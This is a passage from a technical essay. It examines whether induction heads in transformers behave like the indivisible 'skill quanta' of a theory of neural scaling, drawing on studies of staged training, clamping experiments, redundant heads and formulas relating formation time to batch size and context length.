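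Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, provide the clearest evidence of this. They trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters and divided its training into stages with the help of a quantity called the local learning coefficient. This measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Take all the weight settings near a minimum of the loss that are at most $\epsilon$ worse than the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks too, and apart from a logarithmic factor

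$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If a network had a single weight $w$ and its loss were $w^2$, the region would have a width of $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ would be 1/2. If the loss were $w^4$, the valley would be flatter at the bottom and $\lambda$ would be 1/4. A higher coefficient leaves less freedom to change the weights without harm, and one can also read it as a measure of the model's complexity.

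Hoogland and colleagues drew a boundary wherever the estimated coefficient levelled off. They then used other measurements to find out what the model had learned between the boundaries:

| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which tokens tend to follow which. |
| 900–6,500 | It starts to use position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens. The future previous-token and induction heads begin to work with shared parts of the residual stream. |
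| 6,500–8,500 | The future previous-token heads pay more attention to the preceding token. |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two heads in the second layer become induction heads, and in-context learning improves. |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no further significant change. |

The visible improvement again happens within one doubling of training, from 8,500 to 17,000 steps. But the heads had started to connect before step 6,500, when the attention patterns of the future induction heads and the in-context learning score had not yet changed noticeably. The hidden preparation therefore took at least 2,000 steps and possibly more than 7,000. Runs with different random starting weights went through similar stages, although Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that every transformer does.

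*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found a similar slow start in a two-layer model. It measured how sensitive the model's heads were to different kinds of token patterns. Their sensitivity to induction patterns stayed small until about step 2,000, then grew slowly, and began to grow rapidly some time before step 10,000.

Some internal measurements give no early warning. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports retraining a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. The researchers varied the weights slightly and measured how closely the losses on separate copies of a repeated pattern rose and fell together, which would suggest that the model was processing the copies in a related way. The future induction heads' attention scores began to rise just before this measure did.

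The evidence for early progress is rougher in larger models. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Yongzhong Xu studied three models with about a billion active parameters each, using roughly ten checkpoints per model. For each head, Xu estimated how many independent directions its output used across 2,000 test sequences. In all ten eventual induction heads that Xu sampled, this number was already high by the checkpoint at which the head passed the test for induction.

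In Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, the number of directions rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. At that point the head still attended less to the correct target than to an average position. Its attention to the target was 3.9 times the average at 1.07 billion tokens and 172 times at 6.3 billion. Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead in tokens for the number of directions over attention to the target, but the series has no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.3 billion. A separate test of the same model at about 2.1 billion tokens found at least one head already at 125 times the baseline, so the real lead may have been only twofold to fourfold. The number of directions also rises in heads that specialise in something else, so a rise shows that a head has become active but not that it is partway to induction.

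*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examines which training texts help to form induction heads. It reports that influential texts were spread evenly over training, even though the induction scores jumped. The researchers replaced influential texts in the window of formation (steps 1,400 to 1,500) with influential texts from earlier or later in training, and these worked better than random replacements. Induction heads also continued to develop when the researchers hid 95% of the texts in that window from the model.

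The study concludes that the model steadily accumulates what it needs to form induction heads, which appear once it has seen enough tokens. The results make it unlikely that a few special texts trigger the jump. They are weaker evidence for steady accumulation, because texts from all stages could be equally useful even if the circuit grew faster and faster. The test is also limited because hiding most of a 100-step window removes only about 6% of the text the model sees in its first 1,500 steps.

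In very small models, researchers can track the weights directly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that 19 numbers are enough to describe a transformer's training on a minimal task. Three of them grew much larger than the rest and together formed an induction head, and the loss fell as the head emerged. When the researchers let only those three change, training followed almost the same course and was slightly faster. In this model, the delay before the loss fell did not depend on other parts of the network developing first.

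*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) analyzes a two-layer transformer mathematically and likewise finds a plateau before the induction head emerges. The task combines a fixed pattern over four tokens with a pattern that the model must pick up from the context. The model first learns part of the fixed pattern, then makes little visible progress on the other one until the induction head forms quickly.

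### Which kind of suddenness the theory needs

Abruptness can be measured in a model's predictions, its circuits or its weights. Predictions on text that needs induction improve quickly, within about one doubling of training. The attention patterns of induction heads change over much the same period, and Aoyama and Wilcox found that prefix matching rises before in-context learning improves. The weights start to change earlier. Hoogland and colleagues found that previous-token heads and induction heads begin to connect well before either has its final attention pattern.

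As Michaud's description of the induction circuit implies, the skill-quanta theory requires a sudden change only in the model's predictions, not in its weights. The gradient account of learning time even requires progress before the predictions change, since a skill that appears after 1,000 steps must have been developing for much of that time. Early changes in the weights therefore don't count against the theory, but a long period in which a half-formed circuit already lowered the loss substantially would.

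The theory's scaling law requires even less. Let $t_k$ be the time at which a network learns quantum $k$, and let $g(t/t_k)$ be the fraction of that quantum's gain still missing at time $t$. For an instantaneous step, $g$ is 1 before $t_k$ and 0 afterwards. For a slower one it falls gradually. In the additive quanta model, the excess loss is then

$$L(t) - L_\infty = (b-a)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p_k\, g\!\left(\frac{t}{t_k}\right)$$

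Both accounts of learning time make $t_k$ proportional to $k^{\alpha+1}$, so one can write $t_k = T k^{\alpha+1}$. Replacing the sum with an integral and substituting $k = (t/T)^{1/(\alpha+1)}u$ gives

$$L(t) - L_\infty \propto t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)} \int_0^\infty u^{-(\alpha+1)}\, g\!\left(u^{-(\alpha+1)}\right) du$$

The integral does not contain $t$, so it is a constant as long as the missing fraction eventually falls fast enough for the integral to converge. The loss then follows a power law with the same exponent as it would with instantaneous steps, and slower steps change only the height of the curve. A smooth scaling law is therefore not evidence that the individual steps are sudden, and a gradual phase change would not contradict the law.

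A slow step conflicts with the claim that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, but for induction heads the conflict is small. If induction is the first quantum and $\alpha$ is 0.083, the second should form after about 2.1 times as much training, just after a transition lasting one doubling of training has finished. Later quanta would form much closer together. If each of them also took a doubling to form, about 47% of the quanta that a network had begun to learn would still be incomplete at any moment, and the number of learned quanta, $n$, would no longer be a clear count. It is unknown whether rarer skills take that long, because researchers have not followed any of them as closely as induction.

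## Is an induction head one unit or several?

In the skill-quanta theory, Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an "indivisible computational module". An ability that appears suddenly may not meet this definition, because it can still have several parts. The two heads of an induction circuit could act as one unit if they were useless separately but useful together. Experiments on small transformers come close to showing this, but some of the parts are useful on their own.

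### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

In *What needs to go right for an induction head*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied the parts of the circuit separately during training. Their model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. It learned from short sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", in which A and B stand for images of handwritten characters and 0 and 1 for labels. The model had to give the label of the last character, here 0. The researchers assigned labels at random in every sequence, so the model could not memorise a character's label and had to find it earlier in the sequence.

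There were 50 characters and five labels, so guessing among all the labels would be right 20% of the time. Early in training, the model's accuracy reached 50% and stayed there. The model had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one was correct. Then the loss dropped suddenly, induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The trained model also handled characters it had never seen.

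To find out what caused the drop, the researchers used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they replaced some of the network's intermediate results with perfect ones, so the network only had to learn the rest. To clamp matching, for example, they made a head put all its attention on the correct label. If the loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly, the remaining computation had to contain parts that depended on each other. If the loss fell smoothly from the start, the remaining computation was probably a single part.

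The researchers ran these tests on a version of the model with one working head in the second layer:

| What the researchers supplied | What the network had to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the preceding token | Everything else | Nearly the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
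| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the previous-token step, matching and copying interact to produce the sudden drop in loss. Researchers had previously concentrated on how the circuit finds the right position and treated copying as easy. The usual description divides the circuit into two heads rather than these three parts, with matching and copying both inside the induction head.

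The evidence is weaker for the previous-token step than for the other two. The researchers never trained this step with both matching and copying supplied, so they did not observe whether it improves smoothly by itself. Supplying the previous-token step also made the task slightly easier, because doing so separated two kinds of information that normally overlap in the residual stream.

Changing the data gave further evidence that matching and copying are distinct. Adding characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, and adding labels did the reverse. Either change delayed the sudden drop in the full model's loss. When the induction head forms therefore depends on how hard each part is to learn, whereas the theory gives a quantum a single learning time.

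In an ordinary run, however, the parts do not form at clearly separate times. The researchers also tested checkpoints from normal training, supplying perfect matching only during the test. Across these checkpoints, copying improved in a jump too, although it improved smoothly when the network had perfect matching throughout training. A part that is easy to learn in isolation can therefore be delayed until the others form, which is some support for treating the whole circuit as one unit of learning.

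### How smooth parts produce a sudden result

A product of two numbers is enough to reproduce this behaviour. Let $a$ be the quality of one part and $b$ the quality of the other, both close to 0 at first and equal to 1 when perfect. Suppose that the loss depends only on their product:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$$

Gradient descent changes each number at a rate that depends on the other:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab)$$

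These equations express Nanda and Lieberum's explanation of sudden learning, since each part improves slowly while the other is poor. If both start at the same value, the product $s = ab$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(1-s)$$

Starting both at 0.01 gives the middle column below. In the right-hand column, $b$ is already perfect, as in a clamping experiment.

| Time | Loss remaining, both parts learned | Loss remaining, $b$ fixed at 1 |
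|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 13% |
| 2 | 99% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 92% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 59% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

Both numbers grow smoothly, by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, until they approach 1, but the loss hardly changes while their product is still small.

Singh and colleagues added a third part to a two-part model of this kind by Jermyn and Shlegeris. They proved that the point where all three parts are zero is a saddle point, a flat place from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. If every part moves a small distance $\epsilon$ in the right direction, the loss falls in proportion to $\epsilon^3$, compared with $\epsilon^2$ for two parts, so with $\epsilon = 0.01$ the decrease is a hundred times smaller.

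The wait before the product rises is therefore much longer with three parts than with two. If two parts each start at 0.01, the product takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. With three parts, it takes about 98 units to reach 0.1 and only 2 more to reach 0.9. Induction heads in language models form less abruptly than that, while the amount of training roughly doubles. This may be because their parts start out stronger, or because some of the parts improve for reasons unrelated to induction.

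### A part that helps before the others exist

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, found such a reason in a similar task. Each sequence had eight items with their labels, followed by a ninth item from the same class as one of the eight. The network had two layers with one attention head each and a classifier that chose among 32 labels. Its accuracy on new classes rose slowly at first and then jumped to 100%. Attention to the preceding token and attention to the correct label both appeared at the jump.

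Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a formula that had only two adjustable numbers. One, $\beta$, sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it. The other, $\alpha$, sets how strongly the final item matches the first layer's output. Together, the formula and the classifier reproduced the sudden jump and how the full network's behaviour depended on the training data.

An even simpler model shows how these quantities depend on each other. Let $N$ be the number of labels in the sequence, and let $\xi$ measure how well the classifier turns a copied label into the right output. The advantage of the correct label over the other labels in the sequence, in logits, is

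$$z = \frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}\,\xi, \qquad y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + N}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, then $y$ and $z$ are also 0, and perfect attention to the preceding token has no effect. If $\beta$ is 0 and $N$ is 8, only a ninth of the matching strength $\alpha$ gets through. If $\xi$ is 0, the output does not depend on what the attention heads retrieve. The two attention steps and the classifier are thus nested, and each passes through an exponential function. Reddy calls the result a cliff in the loss, with a long, shallow slope followed by a steep fall.

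The classifier can still improve without the other two. Its advantage for labels in the sequence over labels that do not occur there is

$$z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N}\,\xi$$

which is greater than 0 even when $y = 0$. A network with no working induction head can therefore learn to prefer labels that it has just seen. With eight labels in the sequence out of 32, this raises accuracy from 3% to 12.5%, which accounts for the slow early improvement. As $\xi$ grows, improving $\alpha$ and $\beta$ starts to pay, and the network reaches the cliff.

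Reddy tested this explanation by using only eight labels, all of which appeared in every sequence, so the strategy of preferring labels from the sequence gave no benefit. Only two of six runs learned the task, and the other four settled slowly into a worse solution. The crude strategy had apparently been preparing the classifier for the induction head.

Ordinary text resembles the version with 32 labels, because any passage contains only a small share of the vocabulary. A language model can improve its predictions by making recent words more likely, even before it can tell which of them comes next. One-layer models do this. This crude copying could count as an earlier quantum in the skill-quanta theory. But the two quanta would not be independent, because learning one would make the other much easier to learn, so this account requires a version of the theory with prerequisite skills.

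A more recent mathematical account also divides the induction head into three parts. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat and colleagues prove that three numbers, for attention to the preceding item, matching and output, always emerge in a fixed order, and that the total time this takes grows with the square of the context length. Their proofs assume that training starts with all weights at zero and that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data. Under these assumptions, the output number has to change first, because while it is zero, no change in attention can affect the answer.

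The order may be different in real language. In the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues followed, the previous-token heads formed before the induction heads. The model was also learning common sequences of three and four tokens early on, and a head that attends to the preceding token could help with those. If so, the previous-token head is another part that is useful on its own, and the phase change introduces the combination of parts.

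### Counting before matching

In the experiments described so far, each sequence had a single right answer. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues used a task in which the best a model can do is estimate probabilities. They generated each sequence from its own randomly chosen Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The chains usually had two or three symbols. Because the chain changed with every sequence, the model had to work out the probabilities from the sequence itself.

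The best strategy is to look at what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. If symbol $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times before, and symbol $j$ followed it $c_{ij}$ times, the best estimate with $k$ symbols is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

Suppose there are three symbols and the current one is 2. If earlier 2s were followed four times by 0, once by 1 and never by 2, the estimates are 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. Edelman and colleagues call a head that computes these estimates a statistical induction head. It uses the same two steps as an ordinary induction head but spreads its attention over all the matches.

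Their two-layer transformers went through three stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. They soon began to count how often each symbol had occurred in the sequence, regardless of what came before it. This single-token strategy lowered the loss, but then progress almost stopped. After this plateau, the loss dropped quickly as the models switched to counting pairs of symbols. One-layer models never made the switch, even with ten times as much training.

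The researchers also simplified the transformer until they could calculate its first training steps. The first step of gradient descent began to align the second layer, which does the matching. The first layer received no useful gradient before that, so it began attending to the previous position only in the second step. As in Reddy's model, the part closer to the output changed first, which allowed the earlier part to learn.

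Early strategies can also delay an induction head. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains in which all symbols are equally common in the long run, counting single symbols became useless. The transformers then learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of data. Adding sequences for which counting single symbols was the best strategy slowed them down. In Reddy's experiment, by contrast, the network often failed without its early strategy. The results probably differ because counting single symbols needs a second layer that attends to all symbols equally, which is the wrong setting for matching, while Reddy's early strategy trains a classifier that the induction head can use unchanged.

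This sequence of stages fits the theory's idea that skills are learned in separate steps better than its idea that they accumulate. When the models learned to count pairs, their predictions moved away from the single-token strategy. The new skill replaced the old one, whereas in the additive quanta model a new quantum only adds to those already learned.

It is also unclear what counts as the complete skill. In a harder version of the task, where the next symbol depended on the previous two, the models went through four stages. They plateaued at pair counting before they learned to match two symbols at once, so what had been the complete skill in the original task was only a partial version here. Longer matches also help predict natural text, and the Redwood replication found that allowing for two-token matches explained more of an induction head's contribution.

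### Several heads for one job

Networks usually form more than one induction head, which is a further difficulty for the view that an induction head is one unit. In the full model that Singh and colleagues trained, all eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Head 3 developed first and became the strongest.

Deleting any one head other than Head 3 made almost no difference to accuracy, but those seven heads together got about 98% of the answers right without Head 3. When the researchers switched off every second-layer head except one, Head 3 alone also got about 98% right, and Head 2 alone got 75%. The loss fell each time they switched another head back on.

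The connections between the layers overlapped as well. Three heads in the first layer attended to the preceding token. One of them passed its output to three induction heads, another to two and the last to one. The model therefore had several routes to the same answer, and no single pair of heads made up the whole induction circuit.

The network needed only one working head in its second layer to learn the task, though the additional heads sped up learning. The researchers trained it again with only one working head in that layer, trying each of the eight in turn. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network.

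Singh and colleagues also asked whether later heads specialise in correcting the mistakes of earlier ones. Head 3 made relatively more copying errors on two of the five labels, where two heads that formed later made almost none. However, the other heads did not generally do better than usual on the sequences that Head 3 got wrong, so the researchers left the question open.

If each head is a quantum, these results contradict the claim that quanta contribute independently, since how much one head contributes depends on which others are present. If the quantum is the ability the heads share, it can survive the loss of a head, but the network does not acquire it all at once, because performance improves a lot when the first strong head forms and a little more as others form.

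Redundancy also affects the derivation of the scaling law, which assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. Here one head was enough, but the network used eight. This small model had nothing else to learn, so a language model might use its heads more sparingly. Even so, the number of parameters a skill takes up seems to depend partly on how many are available.

### The tokens that would not cluster

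Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by their loss gradients, which could show whether induction behaves as one quantum. If it does, the tokens that depend on it should form one large group.

Michaud and colleagues explain in an appendix that they left these tokens out partly because they are so common that they could have crowded out other skills, and partly because the method had trouble grouping them in early experiments. The researchers gave no figures for those experiments, so readers cannot tell whether the tokens split into a few sensible groups or scattered completely.

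Their filter was also rough, as they acknowledge. It removed a token only if that token completed a three-token sequence that had already occurred in the text. In "Mr Dursley drove home. Later Mr Dursley", the filter would keep the second "Dursley", because "Later Mr Dursley" had not occurred before. Some induction tokens probably remained in the final sample.

The failure could mean that induction is several skills. Different heads might handle different kinds of text, such as names in stories and variables in code, and their gradients would then point in different directions. The overlapping heads in Singh and colleagues' model make this plausible.

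But the method is poorly suited to a skill like induction, even if it is a single skill. For one weight matrix at one position, the gradient is the product of an error vector $\delta$, which depends on the token to be predicted, and an input vector $x$, which depends on the text so far. The similarity of two such gradients is

$$\cos(\delta_1 x_1^\top,\ \delta_2 x_2^\top) = \cos(\delta_1, \delta_2)\,\cos(x_1, x_2)$$

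If the errors and the inputs each have a similarity of 0.1, the gradients have a similarity of only 0.01. An induction head uses the same rule to predict "Dursley" after "Mr" and "seven" after "lamp", but the inputs and outputs differ. Line breaks are easier to group because the output is always the same. In most of the groups that Michaud and colleagues found, the model was predicting the same token each time.

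The method can sometimes group predictions of copied words. In a small model trained on simple children's stories, it found a group in which the model predicts a noun that appeared earlier, such as "sunflower", "wagon" or "letter". The predicted words differ, but their gradients were similar enough for the method to group them. The stories use a small, repetitive vocabulary, which may have made the similarity easier to detect.

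The failed trials are therefore better evidence against the method than against induction being a single unit. They still matter for the theory, because the method produced the theory's main evidence that language consists of quanta. If it cannot detect the best-understood candidate quantum, it could also miss or split many others, and the sizes of the groups it finds are weak evidence of how often each skill is used.

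### A function, a circuit or a learning event?

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of a quantum. Michaud and colleagues call it a module, which suggests a circuit, but also a skill, which suggests a function. Their equations require only a list of separate reductions in loss, each occurring at its own time, so a quantum could also be a learning event.

Olsson and colleagues faced a similar choice with induction heads. They write that the earlier study by Elhage and colleagues used the name loosely for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They chose to define induction heads by behaviour, mainly because the weights of large models with MLP layers are hard to analyse. Under this definition, an induction head is identified by what it does, and the two-step circuit is one explanation of how a network does it.

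The difference matters in GPT-2, which has signs of a second circuit with the same function. GPT-2 adds information about each token's position to the residual stream, and attention heads can copy that information. In the "Mr Dursley" example, an earlier head at the second "Mr" could attend to the first "Mr" and copy its position, 1. A later head could then attend to position 2 and copy "Dursley". Here the earlier head changes the later head's query, whereas in the usual circuit it changes the keys by marking each token with the one before it.

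In other experiments, models also learned the function without the usual circuit. The one-layer models with a smeared key went through the same improvement without a previous-token head. Singh and colleagues forced one head to attend only to the wrong label, making it the reverse of an induction head. The rest of the network solved the task by learning to copy both labels from the sequence and subtract the wrong one.

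The opposite problem arises if one event produces several functions. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the phase change may be when a model first becomes able to combine heads from different layers. Many kinds of composed heads could then form at the same time, and induction heads would just be the easiest to recognise. The smeared-key result limits this possibility, because those models improved when the only thing added was access to the preceding token. But other composed heads could still form alongside induction heads in deeper models.

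The number of quanta in these cases depends on the definition:

| If a quantum is | Two circuits for induction in GPT-2 | Several composed skills forming at once |
|---|---|---|
| a function | one quantum | several quanta |
| a circuit | two quanta | several quanta |
| a learning event | one or two, depending on when they form | one quantum |

Defining a quantum as a circuit gives researchers something to look for inside a network, but redundant heads and overlapping connections make it unclear how to count circuits. Defining it as a learning event fits the clamping experiments best, since parts that depend on each other improve together. But this definition makes the theory almost impossible to refute, because any parts that improve together would count as one quantum.

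Defining a quantum as a function leaves its boundaries vague, as the progression from matching single symbols to matching pairs and longer sequences shows. But the theory needs a use frequency to make its predictions about timing, and only this one of the three definitions gives it directly. Researchers can count how often a function would help predict the next token without knowing which heads perform it or when they formed.

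## What decides when induction heads form?

According to the skill-quanta theory, the more often a skill helps a network predict text, the sooner the network learns it. For induction heads, timing also depends on the batch size, the context length and how easy the circuit is to build. Model size has no measurable effect on it.

Early reports of the formation point varied widely. Aoyama and Wilcox found that induction heads formed after about 64 million tokens in small GPT-2 models but after about 2 billion in Pythia models. They also noticed that changing only the batch size moved the formation point, so token count alone could not explain it. They and Nathan Schneider then measured the effect in 35 models.

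### A formula for the formation point

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. With the smallest model, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences at a context length of 1,024 tokens, and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens at a batch size of 16. They added six Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters, and left out three models whose contexts were too short for induction heads to form. For each remaining model, they took the formation point to be where the prefix-matching score turns from flat to steep. In the latest version of the study, the best fit is

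$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

where $U$ is the number of updates before formation, $B$ the batch size in sequences and $C$ the context length in tokens. Each update covers $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens before formation is

$$N = UBC = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

At a context length of 1,024, $C^{0.62}$ is about 73.5. For a batch size of 16, $B^{0.37}$ is about 2.79, which gives 2,800 updates or 46 million tokens. For a batch size of 512, $B^{0.37}$ is about 10.1, which gives 780 updates or 410 million tokens. With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens.

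The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986. Part of this agreement is automatic, because both numbers are update counts multiplied by the same $BC$. A stricter test is to fit the formula to 28 of the models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. In five such splits, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation.

The researchers also repeated six of the settings with two more random seeds. The formation point varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2% to 16%. The exponent for batch size is less certain than this small variation suggests, because fitting only those six settings gives 0.47 instead of 0.37.

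The formula predicts too early a formation time for the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained, which were not part of the fit. These models had a batch size of about 128 and a context length of 8,192, four times the longest in the fit. The formula puts formation at about 360 updates, or 370 million tokens, but the phase change started at 1 billion tokens or later.

The learning-rate warm-up, which lasted 1.5 billion tokens, may account for the difference, because early updates changed the weights less. If progress is proportional to the learning rate and the warm-up was linear, the first 1,010 or so updates achieve as much as 360 at the full rate, which would put formation at 1.06 billion tokens. The close match may be luck, since the full learning rate may also have differed between the two studies. The GPT-2 runs used to derive the formula all had the same peak learning rate,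 so the formula cannot predict the effect of changing it.

### A fixed number of examples or a fixed number of updates?

With the same text and context length, the example-count account of Michaud and colleagues predicts a constant number of tokens before formation, and their gradient account predicts a constant number of updates. Starting from 2,800 updates at a batch size of 16, the predictions for a batch size of 512 are far apart:

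| Basis of the prediction | Updates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of examples | 87 | 46 million |
| Formula fitted to the models | 780 | 410 million |
| Fixed number of updates | 2,800 | 1.5 billion |

Neither account fits the measurements closely. With a batch 32 times as large, induction heads form after fewer updates, by a factor of 3.6, but after 9 times as many tokens. If they formed after a fixed number of examples, we would expect $U \propto B^{-1}$, whereas a fixed number of updates would give $U \propto B^0$. The measured exponent is −0.37, somewhat nearer to the prediction for a fixed number of updates.

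The choice of metric does not change this conclusion, but it does change how far the result is from each prediction. The exponent was −0.38 when Aoyama and colleagues used the effect on the correct token's logit, −0.49 when they used its average rank, and −0.59 when they used accuracy.

### Could noisy gradients rescue either account?

The gradient from a batch estimates the average gradient over all text. In small batches this estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch size can nearly halve the number of updates needed. In large batches the estimate is already accurate, and adding more sequences helps little. The critical batch size marks the transition. Well below it, a model needs a roughly constant number of tokens, as in the example-count account, while well above it, a model needs a roughly constant number of updates, as in the gradient account.

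A simple formula with this behaviour is

$$U = U_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B^*}{B}\right)$$

where $B^*$ is the critical batch size and $U_{\min}$ is the number of updates needed with perfect gradients. The runs with three seeds make a rough test possible. The table compares the measured averages at a context length of 1,024 with two curves, each chosen to match the first and last measurements:

| Batch size | Measured updates | Power law | Critical batch size formula |
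|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 128 | 970 | 1,410 | 1,050 |
| 512 | 810 | 810 | 810 |

The critical batch size formula comes much closer to the middle value, with $B^*$ at about 54 sequences and $U_{\min}$ at about 740 updates. Aoyama and colleagues noticed that the formation point hardly changes once the batch size exceeds 128, and suggested critical batch size as the reason. However, they saved these models only every 100 million tokens at this stage. At a batch size of 128, the nearest checkpoints were at about 760 and 1,530 updates, so the true value could be closer to the power law's prediction.

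If the formula is right, each of the theory's accounts holds for one range of batch sizes. But the theory does not predict the boundary between these ranges, and existing measurements of the critical batch size do not establish it for induction heads. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training from checkpoints of OLMo, a series of open language models, using several batch sizes for each checkpoint. They looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. This critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The pattern was similar in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters.

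A small critical batch size early in training fits the results for induction heads. But Merrill and colleagues trained each branch for 2 billion tokens, twice the length of a whole run by Aoyama and colleagues, so the branches are too long to measure the critical batch size during the short period when induction heads form.

Researchers also cannot reliably calculate the critical batch size from the gradients. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) proposed estimating it from the gradient noise scale, which compares the variation between examples' gradients with the size of the average gradient. The estimate had the right order of magnitude across a range of tasks, but Merrill and colleagues found that it was several orders of magnitude too low for the OLMo models. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam.

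Adam also suggests another explanation for the intermediate exponent. When Merrill and colleagues multiplied the batch size by $k$, they multiplied the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$, a common rule for Adam. Suppose that, with this adjustment, a model needs $k$ times fewer updates, as the example-count account predicts. If the learning rate stays the same instead, each update is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, and the model needs about $\sqrt{k}$ times as many of them. The result is

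$$U \propto \frac{1}{k}\cdot\sqrt{k} = k^{-0.5}$$

Aoyama and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size, and their four exponents for batch size lie between −0.37 and −0.59. The example-count account could therefore be more accurate than it looks. Repeating the experiment with learning rates adjusted for batch size would test this. Even if the account passed this test, when induction heads form would depend on the training algorithm as well as on use frequency.

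Some theoretical work supports a threshold number of examples, at least for the previous-token head. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention layer that had to output the preceding token at every position. They calculated which attention pattern the training data and the network's starting assumptions jointly favour. With fewer than about 300 training sequences, the favoured pattern was even attention to all positions. Above that number, it switched abruptly to attention to the preceding token. Networks trained with Adam showed the same jump.

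This is the kind of threshold that the example-count account relies on. But it depends on details of the task, such as sequence length, whereas the theory uses the same threshold $\tau$ for every skill. Every position in this task requires copying, so the experiment does not test whether how often a skill is used affects when induction heads form.

### Why context length has a different effect

Doubling either the batch size or the context length doubles the number of tokens per update. But according to the fitted formula, doubling the batch size lowers the number of updates needed to form induction heads by 23%, while doubling the context length lowers it by 35%. Context length has the larger effect because longer contexts also contain more repeated pairs from which a model can learn induction.

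Aoyama and colleagues counted these repeats in their training text. Multiplying their averages suggests that about 1.2% of tokens complete a repeated pair in contexts of 64 tokens, and about 6.3% in contexts of 1,024. If this share is a proxy for use frequency, use frequency rises about fivefold, and the gradient account predicts that the longer context will need about 5 times fewer updates. The example-count account predicts 83 times fewer, because each update also contains 16 times as many tokens. In the runs with three seeds, the number of updates fell from 20,300 to 3,200, a factor of 6.3.

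The gradient account therefore fits well here, but possibly because other effects cancel out. More tokens per update make the gradient less noisy, which should speed up learning, but a longer context also makes the task harder because the head must find the right position among more candidates.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses an artificial task in which training time grows with the square of the context length. Longer sequences have no benefit in this task, because each one requires exactly one act of induction and the gradients contain no noise to reduce. In language, the benefits of longer contexts seem to outweigh the slowdown up to a point. At a batch size of 128, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that very long contexts delay formation, so their formula may apply only while the benefits are still growing. They have not confirmed that harder retrieval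 causes the delay.

### The same text with an easier circuit

All these comparisons change the training data or how much of it goes into each update. In their smeared-key experiment, Olsson and colleagues instead kept the text the same and changed how easily a network could build the circuit.

The smeared key makes the previous-token head unnecessary. At each position $j$, a head uses a mixture of two keys:

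$$k_j^{\text{new}} = m\,k_j + (1-m)\,k_{j-1}$$

The network learns the mixing share $m$, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. If $m$ is small, the key at "Dursley" in "Mr Dursley" mainly describes "Mr", so a query for "Mr" can find "Dursley" directly.

Olsson and colleagues trained these models the same way as their ordinary small models, on the same text in the same order. The phase change came earlier than usual in the two-layer models, and it also occurred in the one-layer models.

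Induction would help predict the text equally often with and without the smeared key. Batch size and context length were also unchanged, so both of the theory's accounts predict the same formation point. Use frequency alone therefore cannot determine when induction heads form. In the ordinary one-layer models, induction would have helped just as often, but the skill did not form at all.

Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once and did not report how much earlier the change came, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The smeared key might also have sped up learning in general, though that would not explain why the one-layer models formed the skill at all.

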